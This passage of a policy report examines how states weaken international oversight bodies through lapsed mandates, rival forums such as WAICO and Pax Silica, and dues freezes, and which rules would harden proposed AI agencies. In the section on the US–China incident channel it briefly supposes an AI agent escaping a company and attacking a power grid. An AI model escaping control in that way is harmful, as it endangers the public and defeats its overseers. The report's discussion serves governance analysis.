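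Russia argued that the sanctions had failed to make the region safer and that the Council should review them regularly and give them an end date. It had made similar arguments for years, and many humanitarian workers also worry about what the sanctions do to ordinary North Koreans. But Russia's veto ended the investigation the panel had begun into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which would break sanctions Russia had voted for.

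The veto ended the official investigation of breaches but not the sanctions themselves, which have no end date. To lift them, the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Fourteen consecutive renewals did not protect the investigation, because Russia's interests had changed with the war.

The sanctions committee also needs a chair, whom the Council's members choose each year. In 2025 they did not settle the appointments until May. In 2026 the post was apparently still empty when Security Council Report published its forecast for August.

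In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), published by 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs, describes the team as a voluntary collective. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. In it, the team wrote that the panel's end had left the world without an effective international mechanism to monitor sanctions breaches.

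A second report covered hacking and the North Koreans who take remote computing jobs abroad under false names. It drew on information from governments, private companies and public sources. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls it one of the most comprehensive accounts of the country's cyber activities. North Korea called the team's work "illegal" and unrelated to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026).

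### What the replacements recovered and lost

| | Interim trade appeals | OPCW attribution team | Sanctions monitoring team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Willing WTO members | OPCW members, by vote | Eleven states |
| Time from the lapse to its first result | 3 years | 2 years and 5 months | 13 months |
| Can it deal with a state that objects? | No | Yes, but the state can refuse access | Yes, but only from outside |
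| What follows from a finding | Binding award and possible retaliation | Members can suspend rights | Whatever each government decides |

The trade arrangement restored full enforcement, but only among the states that volunteered for it. It suits disputes between China and the EU, which both want a working court, but does nothing about the state that left the old one without judges. Its rulings also carry less weight with states that did not join, so the two groups could come to interpret the same trade rules differently.

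The OPCW's members recovered the most. They gave the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks to an existing organisation that already had laboratories, inspectors and a treaty, and the new power bound Syria despite its opposition. The new investigation team also needs no annual renewal. But the members lost the Security Council's authority, including a resolution that required everyone in Syria to cooperate with investigators, and Syria refused to let the new team in. Losing a direct route to UN sanctions mattered less than it might seem, because Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017 that were based on the old inquiry's findings.

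The eleven states that formed a new team to monitor North Korea kept most of the UN panel's information but lost most of its authority. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so a bank in Africa or a port official in Asia could not easily dismiss its findings as Western claims. All eleven members of the new team are allies or close partners of the United States. However, no Russian or Chinese expert can now weaken a report. The old panel's experts had to agree on a text, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing them to remove evidence against Russians.

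None of the replacements could make up for the lost time, because witnesses move away, chemical traces fade and companies delete records. Investigators who start two years late may still find the culprit, as the OPCW's did for Douma, but for those two years a government can expect no official finding against it.

The Syrian case went best because a second body covered the same subject, had a wide membership and could decide by vote. The Security Council imposed the North Korean sanctions, and no other body has authority to monitor them for the UN. An AI body that depends on one council for its mandate would be in the same position.

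### AI mandates that need renewal

The international bodies that now deal with AI depend on renewal to different degrees.

| Body | What members have to agree | When | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | A new mandate, if the work is to continue | By the end of 2028 | Yes |
| UN scientific panel's 40 seats | New appointments, since experts serve for three years | 2029 | No, because the General Assembly can vote |
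| UN panel and Dialogue as bodies | Possibly whether their terms continue | Session that opens in September 2027 | No, for the same reason |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing formal | No date | A government can withdraw only its own institute |

The weapons experts' group is the most vulnerable to a lapse. Under the consensus rule, Russia, the United States or any other party can let it end in 2028 without voting against a treaty. A state could also offer to renew the mandate in exchange for weaker wording. Supporters would then have to accept that wording or lose the group, just as the Council had to choose over Bolivia's draft between an inquiry on the objector's terms and no inquiry.

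The UN panel is safer. The resolution that created it sets no expiry date, so it would probably continue if the Assembly took no decision in the 2027 session. However, each expert's term ends whether or not a successor is ready. The Assembly can fill the seats by vote, so one objection cannot empty the panel as it emptied the Appellate Body. But governments often prefer to wait for consensus even when they could vote, and a delay of a few months could make the panel miss an annual report.

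None of these bodies has the power to name who caused an AI incident. If governments created an inquiry to do so after a serious incident, they would probably give it a short mandate, as they did for Syria, because that is easier to accept. The state or company under suspicion might then have to resist the inquiry for only a year. Even a gap of thirteen months, the time it took to replace the North Korea panel's reports, would give a developer ample time to delete its logs.

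## Moving the work to other forums

Governments moved the work of the UN's North Korea panel and the WTO's appeal judges to new forums because, in each case, one member had stopped it in the old one. Moving work to a new forum can also help a government that wants less oversight.

*Contested Multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes two ways a dissatisfied coalition can use another institution to challenge an existing one. The coalition can take the subject to a body that already exists, or it can create a competing body. Morse and Keohane count either move as a challenge only if an institution with established rules already covers the subject and the alternative's rules conflict with those rules or significantly change them.

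Moving a subject to another forum can strengthen enforcement. In the 1980s the United States and its allies were unhappy with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Developing countries had most of the votes there, and the agency had no effective way to punish a breach. The United States and its allies brought patents and copyright into the trade talks that created the WTO, and from 1995 a state that broke the new rules could face trade retaliation. Many developing countries disliked the new rules, but enforcement was clearly stronger. Whether a move weakens enforcement therefore depends on how the powers of the two bodies compare.

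### What a weak rival costs a stronger body

The invented numbers used earlier to explain why states join weak bodies can also illustrate the effect of a rival body. The state with most to lose from inspection (b = 4, c = 10) would join any body with a strength, s, below 0.5, because the blame for staying out, r, was 3. If a weak rival opens and the state joins that instead, it can tell its critics that it takes part in international governance, so r might fall to 1. It will then join the main body only if −6s is greater than −1, so s must be below about 0.17. The other members must accept a much weaker body or do without that state.

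Losing members can also turn a body's supporters against it. The state with less to lose (c = 3) wanted a strong body because it gained 4 if every member kept the commitment. If departures cut that benefit to 2, its payoff becomes s(2 − 3), and it loses from every increase in the body's powers. Its view of oversight may not have changed, but it would now be accepting inspections that its rivals avoid.

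A rival body can also draw funding away from an existing one, since a government that pays dues to both has less reason to accept an increase in either. Small states may run short of staff before they run short of money. Ten days after the UN's Dialogue closed in Geneva in July 2026, representatives of more than 100 countries attended an AI conference in Shanghai, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras. A ministry with two AI specialists would struggle to prepare for both meetings.

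### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The signatories included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Eight more states soon followed, including Iran and Vietnam, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that tracks standards work in China. WAICO is independent of the UN.

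Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. The table combines his account with SESEC's.

| Subject | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Match members' needs with what other members can supply; help countries build AI skills; align strategies, rules and technical standards; cooperate on research and open-source software; promote global governance and convergence with the UN's work |
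| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Council | Takes decisions in plenary sessions, elects a chair and may set up subsidiary bodies |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions |
| Voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Funding | Annual dues, approved outside contributions and income from projects |
| Membership | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
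| Start | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

None of these tasks involves inspecting a data centre, testing a member's models or judging whether a member has kept a promise. Neither account mentions a penalty for a breach or a procedure for settling disputes. A voluntary organisation has less need for either, because its members have few commitments to break. The Council could perhaps later set up a subsidiary body to test models. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce binding rules without a new treaty, but that would be very different from matching suppliers with customers.

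The voting rule makes decisions harder to block in WAICO than in the WTO or the autonomous weapons talks. If all 29 original signatories ratify, the quorum will be 20, and a meeting of that size will need 14 votes to pass a decision if nobody abstains. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, but that is just short of two-thirds of 20.) If all 37 signatories ratify, the quorum will be 25 and the number of votes needed will be 17. No account of the agreement describes a veto for China.

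China could still have great influence in other ways. It proposed the organisation and will host its staff. Because the organisation can start with three ratifications, China and two close partners could also adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations before most other states join. Stone argues that a leading power takes informal control of the IMF when it cares enough, and the same argument would apply to an organisation based in Shanghai.

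WAICO's members will pay dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. The UN's AI panel shares this weakness, since it can also take money from companies.

### Wider access or a weaker alternative

WAICO offers capacity-building, which governments put first in their submissions to the UN Dialogue. The Dialogue has no capacity-building programme of its own. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, President Xi pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, along with centres to help regions apply AI. The pledge is fairly modest, since even if only WAICO's other 36 signatories received places, each would get about 28 a year.

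Developing countries also have reason to want a second supplier. In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company said it had to restrict foreign access. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describes the controls as brief but thinks such sudden changes can make China look like the steadier partner. In her view, WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. If she is right, WAICO competes little with the UN.

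António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The Hungarian legal scholar András Hárs notes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse the organisation (Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*).

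Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues against WAICO in the CEIAS collection, regarding it as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes state control of information. In his view, WAICO can do this without displacing the UN. It can train officials, convene governments and set technical standards, and its members can then defend Chinese approaches in more influential forums. Blablová likewise expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. But both predictions came within weeks of the signing, and a state that attends a Chinese seminar does not necessarily vote with China.

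According to Hárs, China worked from within the WTO and the WHO, where it thought it could gain enough influence. It set up alternatives, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, when Western governments would not give up their leading positions in institutions like the IMF and the World Bank.

That bank gives some support to each side. China holds about a quarter of its votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Yet Britain, Germany and other Western states joined despite American objections, and the bank financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank and adopted broadly similar environmental and social standards. The Western members had the votes and experience to press for those standards. WAICO has no such members. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country stayed out, and India's World reports that no Western-aligned state is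 likely to join. Their absence leaves China freer to shape WAICO's standards, and Western governments could hardly expect to influence them from outside.

By this report's definition, WAICO has not weakened any AI body so far. The UN's panel has the same mandate as before, and it had no inspectors before WAICO either. There is no sign yet that WAICO has diverted money from the UN, since China still paid its UN dues two months after the signing. The danger is that a state could cite its WAICO membership in a later negotiation as a reason to refuse UN inspectors.

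### Pax Silica and the American preference for partnerships

The United States has also gone around slow or divided global bodies. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law allowed the cargo's seizure. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that agreed to help one another intercept such cargoes. The initiative had no treaty, secretariat or council, so opponents had little to block, but it also had no permanent staff to report on how well its members did.

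Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, applies a similar approach to technology. It covers trusted supply chains for critical minerals, chips, AI infrastructure and advanced systems. Japan and South Korea took part from the start, and India joined in February 2026. The Financial Express presents WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica.

The test used for WAICO gives much the same result for Pax Silica. Its stated purpose is secure supply, and it has taken no power from the UN. But it strengthens the habit of handling chip issues in a group that the United States leads and China cannot join. If the governments that host the chip industry came to see chip tracking as Pax Silica's job, they would have less reason to give tracking information to a global body.

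Pax Silica could also make that body's job easier. To keep chips away from unapproved buyers, suppliers need records of who bought them and where they went, and an international registry would need similar records. But China would have good reason to doubt a count that came only from a partnership meant to reduce its role in the supply chain, and Washington would presumably doubt a count of Chinese chips that came only from WAICO.

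### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments also decided to discuss AI directly with each other. American and Chinese teams did so during economic talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without clearly adopting it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

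The channel is supposed to keep serious incidents from escalating. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom noted that the White House gave no date for it to open, and that the two sides had not said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. The announcements include no way for either side to check what the other reports. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call might still persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But China would have to take Washington's word for it, and other countries might not hear about the call.

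The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether it took place on time, so it is too early to credit the dialogue with any results.

After the summit, Trump told reporters why he would not share more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, but the economist Alicia García Herrero writes in the CEIAS collection that recent Chinese models come close to the best.

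Even if Trump is right about the lead, his reason applies only to some kinds of information. A country that shares its training methods or model weights may lose an advantage. A country warning another government about a runaway agent would have to describe what the agent was doing, how to recognise it and whether it was still running. Those facts might expose an embarrassing failure, but they would seldom help anyone build a better model. If the United States also refused to share them, protecting its lead would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

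Similar channels have had different histories. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were essentially offices for exchanging messages. The centres soon carried the notifications that their missile treaties required, including notice of inspections, and so became part of verification. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was working.

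### Whether several bodies are sturdier than one

International AI oversight might be harder to weaken if several forums could carry it out. Suppose three bodies can each do the same job, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are blocked in the same year is less than 3 per cent. The work of attributing chemical attacks in Syria continued in another forum after the first was blocked.

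The advantage disappears if the same state can block all three bodies, since the risk goes back to 30 per cent. Separate bodies also cost more. Suppose governments have €40 million to spend and each body needs €10 million for its offices and management. A single body would have €30 million left for inspections, while three would share €10 million.

Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of institutions can adapt faster than a single comprehensive one, and that willing states can go ahead on one problem without waiting for agreement on the rest. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers the same choice for AI. It warns that a central body could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many. But it also warns that governments can choose whichever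 forum suits them, and recommends watching whether the separate bodies organise themselves or prove inadequate.

For now, the argument that several forums are sturdier than one hardly applies to AI monitoring. The UN panel, WAICO, Pax Silica and the US–China channel do different jobs, and none of them can make a state open a data centre to inspectors. If one failed, it would leave no inspection work for the others to take over.

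### Signs of replacement and signs of preparation

A forum can help oversight at first and later limit it, as the nuclear inspectorate shared by Argentina and Brazil did. Both countries distrusted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and stayed out of it. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The same year they signed an agreement that also brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and both joined the NPT before the end of the decade. But neither accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to treat the joint arrangement as sufficient for sensitive sales until the two countries accepted the protocol, which reduced the pressure on them to do so.

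A forum's founding text is therefore weak evidence of what it will do to other bodies. Its members' later conduct is a better guide.

| What to watch | Suggests replacement | Suggests preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in other bodies | Members cite the new forum as a reason to refuse inspections elsewhere | Members support inspections elsewhere and offer the forum's help |
| Information | Test results and incident reports stay with members | Outsiders receive them in a form they can check |
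| Money and people | Members pay the new forum on time and let dues elsewhere fall behind | Members keep up both |
| Powers | Years of seminars and statements | Shared tests, then visits by other members' experts |
| Links | Standards that conflict with those of the wider body | An agreement on how the two will divide the work |

A young forum will hold seminars before it does anything harder, so a lack of inspections in its first two years proves little. The most telling of these signs would be a state citing the forum as a reason to refuse powers to another body, because this shows that the state wants the forum as a way to block monitoring and enforcement elsewhere.

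Other members could test both governments' intentions at the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. They could ask China to have WAICO's technical work reported to the UN panel, and ask both governments for a summary of the incidents that passed through their channel. Either government might have an honest reason to refuse, such as an ongoing investigation, but a refusal that also covered incidents closed long before would be harder to excuse.

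## Rules that make a body harder to weaken

Most of the methods described so far work because nothing changes unless members agree. Without agreement, a text fails, a limit stays loose or a judge's seat stays empty. Negotiators can write rules that change this default, for example by allowing a vote or letting a mandate continue when members cannot agree. A determined state can often get around these rules too, but it usually has to do so openly.

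### Voting when consensus fails

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to consider, before approving a weapons export, whether the buyer might use the weapons for serious abuses. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft at a UN conference that worked by consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Governments fail to agree on an Arms Trade Treaty—again* (2013). Five days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*.

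Supporters could move this fast because they had prepared. In its *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly on 24 December 2012* (2012), the UN General Assembly kept the treaty on its agenda and asked for a report as soon as possible after the conference's last day. The current mandate on autonomous weapons has no such fallback and ends with another decision by consensus.

Nicaragua's delegate warned that a vote would "squander an opportunity for universality". By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, but the United States and Russia were not among them. In 2021–25 the United States made 42 per cent of the world's major arms exports (SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, 2026) and Russia made 6.8 per cent (Defaiya, *SIPRI*, 2026), which together is almost half. But the vote does not explain the American absence, because the United States voted for the treaty and signed it, and a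 later administration told the UN in 2019 that it would not join. China abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020.

The conference's president had written each draft to attract consensus, and the Assembly's vote adopted the resulting text without strengthening it. Pakistan's delegate, who voted in favour, complained that the text had no clear way to hold exporters to account. In August 2026 the treaty's members also warned that unpaid dues put future meetings at risk, according to the secretariat's report on their annual conference.

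The text of the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which took effect in January 2026, provides for a fallback vote. The table applies the agreement's voting thresholds to 104 parties, the number reported by allAfrica, and assumes that all of them vote.

| Type of decision | Majority | Votes needed | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| By consensus | No objection | – | 1 |
| Most questions of substance, such as where to put the secretariat | Two-thirds | 70 | 35 |
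| Protected areas, the budget and sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources | Three-quarters | 78 | 27 |

The 22 African parties, for example, would need five more votes to block a protected area. A party that loses such a vote can still object and exempt itself from the measure, but it must justify the objection on one of a few permitted grounds and renew it every three years. Negotiators included this option reluctantly, according to IDDRI (2026), a French policy institute.

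An exemption does less damage than a veto because the measure still applies to everyone else. But if the objector owns most of the ships that fish in the area, the measure will protect very little. Nobody has yet used the voting rules on a protected area because the parties hold their first conference in January 2027.

### Tightening limits without a new treaty

An amendment to a treaty usually binds only the states that ratify it, so a reluctant member can keep the old limits by doing nothing. The Montreal Protocol, however, lets its parties adjust the timetable for phasing out the ozone-depleting chemicals it already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against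 it.

The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. The parties changed this in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. They have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, but a state considering an objection knows it could be outvoted, so it has a reason to bargain.

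The procedure does not cover new chemicals. HFCs, which replaced CFCs, warm the climate. To limit them, the parties had to adopt an ordinary amendment in 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it. Tighter limits also do not improve monitoring. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was still producing a banned CFC, and later research traced much of it to eastern China.

An AI agreement that capped the computing used to train a model would probably need a similar procedure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year.

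The World Health Organization (WHO) instead binds every member to changes in its International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks, unless the member rejects them by a deadline. In June 2024 the members adopted a package that included a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the rules. The United States rejected the package in July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that it threatened American sovereignty. The package took effect for most other members that September.

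Suppose that, of 190 states, 100 would ratify an amendment, 20 oppose it, and 70 have no strong view and would never act on it. If the amendment binds only states that ratify it, it binds 100. If it binds every state that does not object, it binds 170, because the 70 that do nothing are included. The 20 opponents can still stay out by objecting.

Rules that bind members unless they reject them can leave members with different obligations. In 2022 the WHO's members shortened the time for rejecting future changes to the International Health Regulations from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change and kept the 18-month period. Their decision was reasonable, because a parliament may need more than ten months to study rules that will bind the country unless the government rejects them.

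### Going ahead without the objectors

States that want an agreement can also apply it among themselves. A group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members tried twice to add an agreement on digital trade to the organisation's rules, but other members blocked it. India, one of the main objectors, argues that the whole membership should adopt trade agreements by consensus, according to CNA's *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*.

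On 28 March 2026, 66 members that account for about 70 per cent of world trade adopted interim arrangements to bring the agreement into force without the objectors. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, a senior European diplomat called this a strong message to India and others that the group would go ahead even if they used consensus to block progress. The agreement covers areas such as electronic signatures and consumer protection, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions.

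The group has not yet put the agreement into effect. It enters into force only after 45 members have formally accepted it, according to a joint statement by several governments (DFAT, *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements*, 2026). The participants are aiming for mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

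The objectors have also questioned the group's use of WTO staff. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that, in a long debate in July, Pakistan had no objection to the agreement's substance but said that WTO members had not approved the director-general's role in receiving ratifications or the secretariat's help with disputes. India asked for the legal basis of the arrangements, and the United States said that the agreement "is not a WTO agreement". The director-general replied that her role was lawful. If the objectors prevail, the group can still apply its rules, but it may have to pay for its own staff.

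WTO members have found other ways around a veto. When Brazil opposed a four-year extension of the wider ban on digital customs duties, 19 members, including the United States and Japan, put their own version into effect on 8 May 2026, according to The Nation Thailand. Another group wrote common rules on regulating services into each country's existing list of commitments. Kazakhstan did this in October, according to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026).

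These arrangements suit trade because countries that share rules gain from trading with one another, even if others stay out. The interim appeal arrangement is useful for the same reason. But an agreement against dangerous AI training would protect its members much less if a leading developer's home country stayed out.

### Protecting money, staff and mandates

A body's dues could rise with inflation each year unless members voted to stop the increase. If stopping it had required a two-thirds vote, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might have kept the €51 million it lost to the freeze for 2026 and 2027. In 2022 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the basic budget, but each step needed its own vote. Members approved increases of 20 per cent in 2023 and 2025. A rule for setting dues cannot force a state to pay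 them, however. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 without paying what it owed for the previous two years.

Loss of the vote is the usual penalty for unpaid dues, and the threat of it has sometimes led large states to pay. By 1999 the United States was close to the UN's limit of two years' arrears, and Congress released enough money to keep the American vote. Congress also set conditions, and the other members later cut the US share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent.

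The UN's penalty for late payment, the loss of a state's vote in the General Assembly, failed in the 1960s when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for certain peacekeeping missions. To avoid a confrontation with Moscow, the Assembly held almost an entire session without voting. The United States then stopped insisting on the penalty and reserved the right to withhold money itself. Suspending votes automatically after one year of arrears would put more pressure on late payers, but members might not enforce the rule against a state they were afraid of losing.

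A fixed term protects the head of a secretariat only if members cannot easily end it early, as José Bustani's dismissal from the chemical weapons inspectorate showed. The prospect of reappointment also gives states influence, because a head who wants a second term has reason not to offend those that can block it. In 1996, 14 of the Security Council's 15 members supported a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed it.

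The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has better protection. The prosecutor serves a single nine-year term, and members can end it early only for serious misconduct or a similar failing, and only if a majority of all members agree. But governments can put pressure on an official in other ways. The United States, which does not belong to the court, sanctioned one prosecutor in 2020 and the next in 2025.

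A mandate is also safer if it continues until members vote to end it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar rule for sanctions. If a party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so in 2025 Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Instead, they kept the sanctions committee from meeting.

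An open-ended inquiry would still be vulnerable, because members would have to appoint its staff and pay for its work. It could also continue after it was no longer useful. One answer is to require a review every few years but let the mandate continue if the review ends in disagreement.

### Do strong rules keep powerful states out?

The main objection to all these rules is that powerful states will not join a body that can outvote them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 seems to support this objection. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines were frustrated with the consensus talks in Geneva, so they negotiated separately, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for a long transition period and an exception for mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and both Koreas also stayed out.

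The treaty still achieved a lot without them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and several states outside it stopped exporting mines for many years.

Recent withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty are stronger evidence for the objection. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war leave until the war ends. These governments had accepted the ban for years but came to see it as too dangerous while their most threatening neighbour ignored it.

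The mine treaty is a poor test of strong monitoring, however, because members report on themselves and the treaty has no standing inspectorate. The great powers stayed out because they wanted to keep their mines, and weaker monitoring would not have changed that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger inspections, and stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote, yet all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it. The United States also accepted reverse consensus when it helped create the WTO. Powerful states sometimes accept strict rules if they want others to keep the same commitment. This fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors that states need stronger enforcement when they promise one another more.

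In these two cases, the United States later gave itself the right to refuse chemical inspections and deprived the WTO of appeal judges. Strong founding rules may therefore persuade a powerful state to join without ensuring that it keeps cooperating. Negotiators can at least prevent any single member from stopping the body's work.

### Why coverage times strength misleads

Negotiators may have to choose between a weak body with almost everyone in it and a strong body with few members. A simple way to compare them is to multiply the share of the world's most advanced compute that each body covers by its strength, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, a body that covers 95 per cent at a strength of 0.2 scores 0.19, and one that covers 20 per cent at a strength of 0.9 scores 0.18, so the two look almost equally good by this measure.

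Suppose one leading state has 45 per cent of the compute, a second has 30 per cent, and everyone else has 25 per cent. Each leader is willing to hold back from a dangerous training run only if it is confident that the other will too. Let the body's strength, s, be the chance that it catches a secret run. If a leader gains 3 by cheating and loses 6 when caught, its expected gain from cheating is 3 − 6s, which is positive whenever s is below 0.5.

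| Body | Coverage | Strength | Score | Does it deter both leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 95% | 0.2 | 0.19 | No, because cheating still pays |
| Some smaller states | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | No, because neither leader belongs |
| Everyone except the second leader | 70% | 0.9 | 0.63 | No, because the second leader is free to race |
| The two leaders alone | 75% | 0.6 | 0.45 | Yes |

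The third body has the highest score, but the first leader would have little reason to stay in it while its rival advanced quickly outside. The Baltic states left the mine treaty for a similar reason. The score is misleading because a body can score well despite weak monitoring if its coverage is wide, or despite a missing rival if its monitoring is strict. Two leaders will restrain themselves only if both are members and the body has a good enough chance of catching either one breaking the rules. Until both conditions are met, slightly wider coverage or stronger monitoring raises the score but may not change what either leader does.

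The example leaves out what happens later. A weak body that includes nearly every state could gain powers after an accident, as the WHO did after SARS. The strong body of smaller states might also matter more than its 20 per cent suggests, if its members included the Netherlands and Taiwan. Their governments could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines without inspection. That would give the leading states a reason to accept monitoring, but also a reason to build their own factories.

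## How proposed AI bodies would hold up

No international AI agency has its own inspectors yet, so the only way to test a proposed one is to check how its written rules would hold up against the methods states use to weaken such bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counted 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Four designs differ enough to be worth comparing.

One proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. The strictest design is the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft was published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than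 people would kill everyone. A further proposal is a direct pact between the United States and China in which each side would inspect the other, as Washington and Moscow did under their START treaties on nuclear weapons.

| | IAEA-style agency | IAIO | ISIA | US–China pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 35-state Board, mostly by simple majority | A board that founders have yet to design | 15-state Executive Council, mostly by simple majority | Both governments, by consensus |
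| Who pays | Members, on a fixed scale, plus donors | Dues unsettled; each state funds its own regulator | Members, on a scale based on the UN's, plus donors | Each side pays its own costs |
| Who inspects | The agency's staff | National regulators, audited by the IAIO | The agency's staff | Officials from the other side |
| Who finds a breach | The Board | The IAIO, by withholding a certificate | The Executive Council | Each side for itself |
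| What follows | Loss of aid or rights, and referral to the Security Council | Other countries restrict trade | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Suspension, retaliation or withdrawal |

### An IAEA for AI

An AI body modelled on the IAEA is the best-known proposal and the least developed. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of the most advanced AI models, backed by 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories asked companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross agreed thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the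 IAEA (Anews, 2026, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*).

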